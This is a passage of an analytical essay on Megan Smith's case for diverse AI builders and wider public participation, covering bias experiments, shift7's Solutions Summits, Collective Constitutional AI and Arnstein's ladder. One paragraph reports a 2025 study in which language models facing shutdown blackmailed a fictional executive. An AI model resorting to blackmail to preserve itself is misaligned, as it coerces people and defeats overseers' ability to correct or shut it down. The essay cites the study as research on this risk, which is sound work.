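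Biased data was the main cause of biased predictions. Better data helped directly, but about a third of the benefit came from the engineers, who worked longer and responded more to incentives when their data were good. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mostly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. The technical paper reduced bias among engineers who understood it. Most did not follow its advice, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder.

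Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that code was less biased when written by women, members of minorities, or engineers who showed less implicit bias about gender and careers on a psychological test. This counts against the idea that diverse engineers notice more, particularly in the case of women, since the data included sex and women might have been expected to spot a problem with it. The result is much weaker evidence about race, because only about 5% of the engineers, or roughly 20 people across four conditions, were Black or Latino. The study could easily have missed a real difference in so small a group. The engineers also worked alone, so nobody could question a colleague's work.

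VentureBeat first reported this result under a headline saying that white men were the worst at reducing AI bias, then corrected the headline and text because it had misinterpreted the paper.

The experiment did find that averaging predictions across sexes gave more accurate results than averaging two men's predictions. Two men's errors were more likely to be correlated, so averaging their predictions tended to preserve the mistakes they shared. Women's predictions were just as good but wrong in different places.

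The gain follows from a standard formula. If two engineers' errors each have variance s² and a correlation of r, the average of the two errors has variance (s² + s² + 2rs²)/4 = s²(1 + r)/2. When s² is 1, averaging reduces the variance to 0.9 if the correlation is 0.8, to 0.7 if it is 0.4, and to 0.5 if it is zero. These correlations are illustrative, but they show how a mixed pair can beat a uniform pair even when all four engineers are equally good.

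The formula also shows that averaging can't remove a bias the programs share. Suppose that every engineer's program underrates women by the same amount, b, because the programs all learned from the same skewed data. The average of any two programs will then also underrate women by b. For women, the expected squared error is b² + s²(1 + r)/2, and a mixed pair reduces only the second term. With b at 0.5, lowering the correlation from 0.8 to 0.4 cuts the total from 1.15 to 0.95, but women's predicted scores are still half a point too low on average. Better data would reduce b itself. Mixing therefore improves accuracy, but it makes a system fairer only where the engineers' biases differ.

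Hiring a mixed team also doesn't guarantee this gain. In the experiment, each engineer built a complete program and the researchers averaged the predictions afterwards, whereas a typical team builds one product together. If a senior engineer picks the method and everyone else follows, the team may produce only one set of errors, however diverse it is. Building separate prototypes would preserve the differences, but the team would have to do the work twice.

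## Wider participation in deciding what AI is for

In government, Smith's third claim was the modest one that officials should bring everyone into the conversation about AI. In July 2017, after she had left office, Elon Musk called AI an existential risk to civilisation. On November 14, ten months after her departure, Smith told a Fortune summit in California that a "robot apocalypse" could happen, according to *Former U.S. CTO* (Shen, 2017). She hoped people could avoid it "if we broaden participation" and "think a lot about what values we want".

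Smith did not say how likely it was. She said of Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had given similar warnings, "maybe they're right, maybe they're not. But let's at least try." She was concerned that AI might learn from records of what people do, and "we do some bad things", and that people might turn it into a weapon. She therefore wanted open discussion of weaponised AI and of what control anyone could put on it, but added, "Even then we might not be able to." Her comment is more cautious than the article's headline, which presents the piece as an explanation of how to stop the apocalypse.

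On the same panel, Puneet Kaur Ahira, who founded shift7 with Smith, said that about 10,000 people in roughly seven countries were coding all of AI, and that "we're training on datasets that are very biased". Ten thousand people were about one in 700,000 of the world's population at the time. Her count was clearly rough, but ten times as many people would still have been only one in 70,000.

### From "weaponized" platforms to "who"

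In March 2018 Smith appeared with Fei-Fei Li at the South by Southwest festival in Texas. The organisers' programme, SXSW's *Democratizing AI for Individuals & Organizations*, said that realising AI's promise "rather than its potential threats" required a much more diverse set of creators and the widest possible access to the technology. Smith's own reported remarks were about bias. VentureBeat's *AI doesn't belong to just a few tech giants in Silicon Valley* (2018) quotes her on the need to "not constrain ourselves to the mistakes of the past". She cited the *Gender Shades* audit and research from the University of Southern California on who gets to speak in films.

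Later that year, at a conference in Ontario, someone asked Smith about Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. According to ITBusiness.ca (2018), she replied that designers begin with idealistic plans for a product, "but then it gets weaponized". She thought people should own their "digital self" and have some say over it, but said the challenge was "not to over-regulate" platforms she considered extraordinary for communities. She was talking about social media, so her answer is weak evidence of her position on AI regulation, but it does suggest that when she asks for wider participation she is not necessarily asking for more government control.

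Smith was blunter about the industry at an online event in January 2021. "It's just not for the tech community to decide" how to fix the social problems that technology worsens, she said in Axios' *Global data-driven change*, because of the "extraordinary bias" in its hiring. On how government should handle problems that involve both technology and policy, she said the key was "less about what and more about who", meaning who is on government and technology teams and how to include more of society.

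Choosing who takes part in decisions about AI does not settle what it should be used for. A representative panel still has to decide whether a court should use a risk score, and its members may disagree as sharply as any other group. Smith would presumably reply that the right people will find better answers than she could. That is reasonable for practical problems, where people can see whether a solution works, but less so for disputes over values, where a wider group may just disagree more.

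She gave a fuller version soon afterwards in LaBossiere Podcast's *#2*, which refers to recent events that date it to early 2021. She called "one room making everything for everybody else" disastrous, even when the people in the room mean well, because they lack others' experience. She also raised the idea of something like a Hippocratic oath for engineers.

Her remarks on AI are harder to find after that. An undated article in The Sociable reports that she named inclusion as one of the biggest challenges in technology, especially in AI. The latest relevant appearance found is a September 2024 Harvard forum with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, covered in The Harvard Crimson's *Former U.S. Tech Officer, Taiwanese Minister Talk Technology And Democracy at IOP*. The Harvard Ash Center's summary, *Building a Digital Democracy with Audrey Tang and Megan Smith*, lists participatory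 governance as a theme and records the panellists' view that people closest to an issue have some of the best ideas for solving it. Smith has long argued something very similar, but the summary attributes this view to the panel as a whole. She was still a Harvard fellow a year later, according to the Shorenstein Center's *Fall 2025 Fellows*.

Smith also has a role at Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League. The notes to the Danielle Newnham Podcast episode *Megan Smith, Founder of Shift7, Ex-US CTO to President Obama*, recorded during the pandemic, list her as an adviser. A 2024 notice from the Shorenstein Center lists the League among her boards. Neither source describes what she does there, so the League's achievements are weak evidence of her influence.

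### How shift7 looks for solutions

At shift7, Smith put wider participation into practice through a method called "scout and scale". The company looks for people who have already found a solution that works, then connects them with money, partners and others doing similar work. She borrowed the idea from venture capitalists, who find and back promising founders rather than inventing companies themselves. Most founders they back come from a few well-connected places, and scout and scale is meant to reach people everywhere else.

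The main example is the United Nations Solutions Summit, first held in 2015, an hour after the UN's members adopted 17 Sustainable Development Goals on matters such as poverty, health and climate. Beforehand, the organisers asked online who was already working on the goals. Entrants needed at least a prototype. In the LaBossiere Podcast interview, Smith said there were 800 submissions from 131 countries.

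The reviewers are volunteers who, like the entrants, answer an open call. The organisers balance them by sex, region and topic because, as Smith explained, a balanced group of reviewers will choose balanced winners. A general committee and a youth committee, whose members are 30 or under, narrow the field. Each winner then gives a four-minute talk at the UN, and partners such as the Skoll Foundation, which funds social entrepreneurs, help the projects grow.

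In 2019 over 1,400 people from 141 countries applied, and the organisers had 10 places for innovators. Smith told *Increment* that year that the 1,400 included people applying to join the selection committee, so these figures don't give the success rate for projects. The earlier summits had chosen more than 50 innovators over five years. Smith describes many of their projects with enthusiasm, but she doesn't compare the winners' later progress with that of entrants who narrowly missed out, so it is hard to tell how much the "scale" half of the method adds.

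Few of these projects concern AI, and most involve technology in general. The clearest case of AI is Darewin, a group from the first summit that applied machine learning to whale sounds to see whether people could understand them. The others Smith mentions include shared cold storage for market traders, bamboo bicycles from Ghana, a floating workshop on the Amazon and drones that plant trees. A fellowship that shift7 started with MIT supports Native American innovators in energy, housing and farming, and a tour of 25 American cities promoted technology jobs.

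The company's direct work on AI is smaller. In *Equity & Inclusion*, shift7 describes its work on algorithmic bias as "evangelism and consciousness raising" through speeches, workshops, training and publications. It also collaborates with the film researchers Smith cited in Texas, who use AI to detect human bias by measuring how long people of each sex, race and age appear and speak on screen.

Even a large Solutions Summit for AI would only help people with their own projects. It wouldn't give them a say in what the leading laboratories build. The drafting of the UN's 2015 goals is a closer model for giving people that say. Smith contrasts these goals with the earlier Millennium Development Goals, which a smaller group wrote. For the 2015 goals, the UN invited all kinds of people to voice their priorities, and Susan Alzner, another shift7 co-founder, worked on that public engagement. An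 equivalent for AI would ask the public to help choose the aims before anyone looked for solutions.

### Choosing values and getting a system to follow them

When Smith raised the robot apocalypse in 2017, she had recently signed the October report's letter, which called human-level general AI "very unlikely" within 20 years. The two statements are compatible, because a very unlikely event can still happen and a dangerous weapon needn't have general intelligence. But the forecast now looks doubtful. Halfway through those 20 years, AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they often complete programming work that would take a skilled person a day or more. Their abilities remain uneven, and people disagree about what "human-level" means. The period runs until 2036, but few people who follow the field would still call human-level general AI "very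 unlikely" by then.

Smith's hope requires people to choose good values and AI systems to act on them, and wider participation mainly helps with the choice. As a hypothetical example, suppose that developers working alone have a 60% chance of choosing acceptable values, and that a system has a 70% chance of reliably following whatever values it gets. If the two are independent, the chance that both go well is 42%. If wider participation raised the first figure to 90%, the combined chance would rise to 63%. But even if participation made the choice of acceptable values certain, the combined chance could not exceed 70% without better methods of training and control.

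*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) shows why the second figure is below 100%. The researchers gave 16 language models control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model discovered that an executive planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Models from every developer tested sometimes resorted to blackmail, and Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs. The scenario was contrived to leave the models few other options, and these are 2025 models, so the rates don't predict what current ones do in ordinary use. Still, almost any public assembly would have approved a rule against blackmail, and explicit instructions not to use personal information as leverage reduced the blackmail but did not end it.

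Participation could help with control indirectly, because a worried public might demand more testing or a slower release. Smith's claim is also stronger for weaponised AI, where the danger begins with a human decision to build or use the weapon, since public pressure can change such decisions.

The aim in the 2018 festival programme was to put AI in the hands of the largest possible community, which would include some people who want to cause harm. Smith's two worries conflict over this wider access, unless participation means having a say in how a powerful system behaves without necessarily having a copy of it.

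### A constitution from a thousand Americans

*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), by Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, describes the best-known attempt to give the public such a say. The AI company Anthropic ran it in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. Anthropic already trained its models on a "constitution", a written list of principles. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers to fit the principles, and is then trained on an AI's judgements of which of two answers fits them better. Whoever writes the list therefore directly influences the model.

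About 1,000 Americans, selected to be broadly representative by age, sex, income and region, proposed rules and voted on one another's proposals through Polis, an online platform. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Polis groups people who vote alike, and the researchers favoured statements with support in every group. Roughly speaking, the platform multiplies the groups' rates of agreement. Suppose one group contains four-fifths of the participants and another contains the rest. If 95% of the larger group but only 30% of the smaller one like a rule, it has 82% support overall but scores only 0.95 × 0.30, or about 0.29. A rule that 80% of each group like has slightly less support overall but scores 0.64. This protects a minority from being outvoted, but it also excludes the most divisive questions. For example, participants split over whether AI should put the common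 good or individual liberty first, and neither rule was selected.

About half of the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The researchers trained one model on each constitution and found them about equally good at language and mathematics, and equally helpful and harmless in conversation. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine social categories of a standard test, including age, race and disability.

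Many questions in that test lack the information needed to answer them. For example, a model might be told that a grandfather and grandson were booking a taxi, then be asked who struggled with the phone. The right answer is that nobody can tell. The bias score for such questions is (1 − accuracy) × (2b − 1), where b is the share of the model's guesses that follow the stereotype. A model that guesses on 20 questions out of 100, and follows the stereotype in 15 of them, scores 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. If it guesses on only four and follows the stereotype in three, it scores 0.02, because it guesses less often, even though the same share of its guesses follow the stereotype. That is an improvement for users, but it doesn't mean the underlying associations have gone.

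The result is encouraging for Smith because public input coincided with lower bias. But the experiment compared two lists of rules, and Anthropic's staff could have written the public's list themselves, so it can't show that the public's involvement mattered, except in the sense that the staff had not written that list. The test also measured answers to questions, which is very different from checking how a model behaves when it controls a company's email.

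In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to contentious requests, then compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The participants mostly agreed with the document. Where they disagreed, OpenAI adopted some changes and put off or rejected others.

### Consultation without power

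Critics of such exercises usually object to that last step. Sherry Arnstein, an American policy analyst, made the general argument in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), which ranks forms of participation by how much power citizens get. Consultation is the fourth of eight rungs, and Arnstein classed it as tokenism because people may speak but have no assurance that anyone will act. On this view, the companies' exercises resemble the White House's call for comments in 2016. Anthropic's exercise had some effect, since the company later added a principle on disability rights from the public's list to the constitution for its Claude 3 models, but the company chose which principle to take.

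Smith's own examples support the critics. In the podcast she recalled that Kodak had tuned its film for light skin, so darker faces came out with little detail. She said Kodak fixed this because chocolate and furniture companies complained about their advertising photographs. The people whose faces the film obscured had already known about the fault, but the advertisers had more commercial leverage. She also asked why Facebook had not made Rohingya technologists senior vice presidents during the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar. This proposal ranks much higher on Arnstein's ladder than anything the AI companies have tried with the public, because a senior vice president can assign engineers to a problem and a survey respondent can't.

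Outsiders can sometimes get companies to improve their AI systems without having a formal role. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested systems from the three companies that *Gender Shades* had named. All three had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. The companies may have differed in other ways, but the pattern suggests that public embarrassment led the named companies to make improvements that goodwill had not.

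Governments can back public consultation with laws as well as the threat of embarrassment. In March 2024, while Tang was minister, Taiwan's digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen numbers and convened about 450 people online to discuss fraudulent advertising, including adverts with AI-generated fakes of celebrities. In July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law with new duties for the platforms that carry such adverts. Fraud was already a political priority in Taiwan, so the law might have passed without the consultation. The law also governs what platforms may publish, while the companies that train AI models still decide the values in them.
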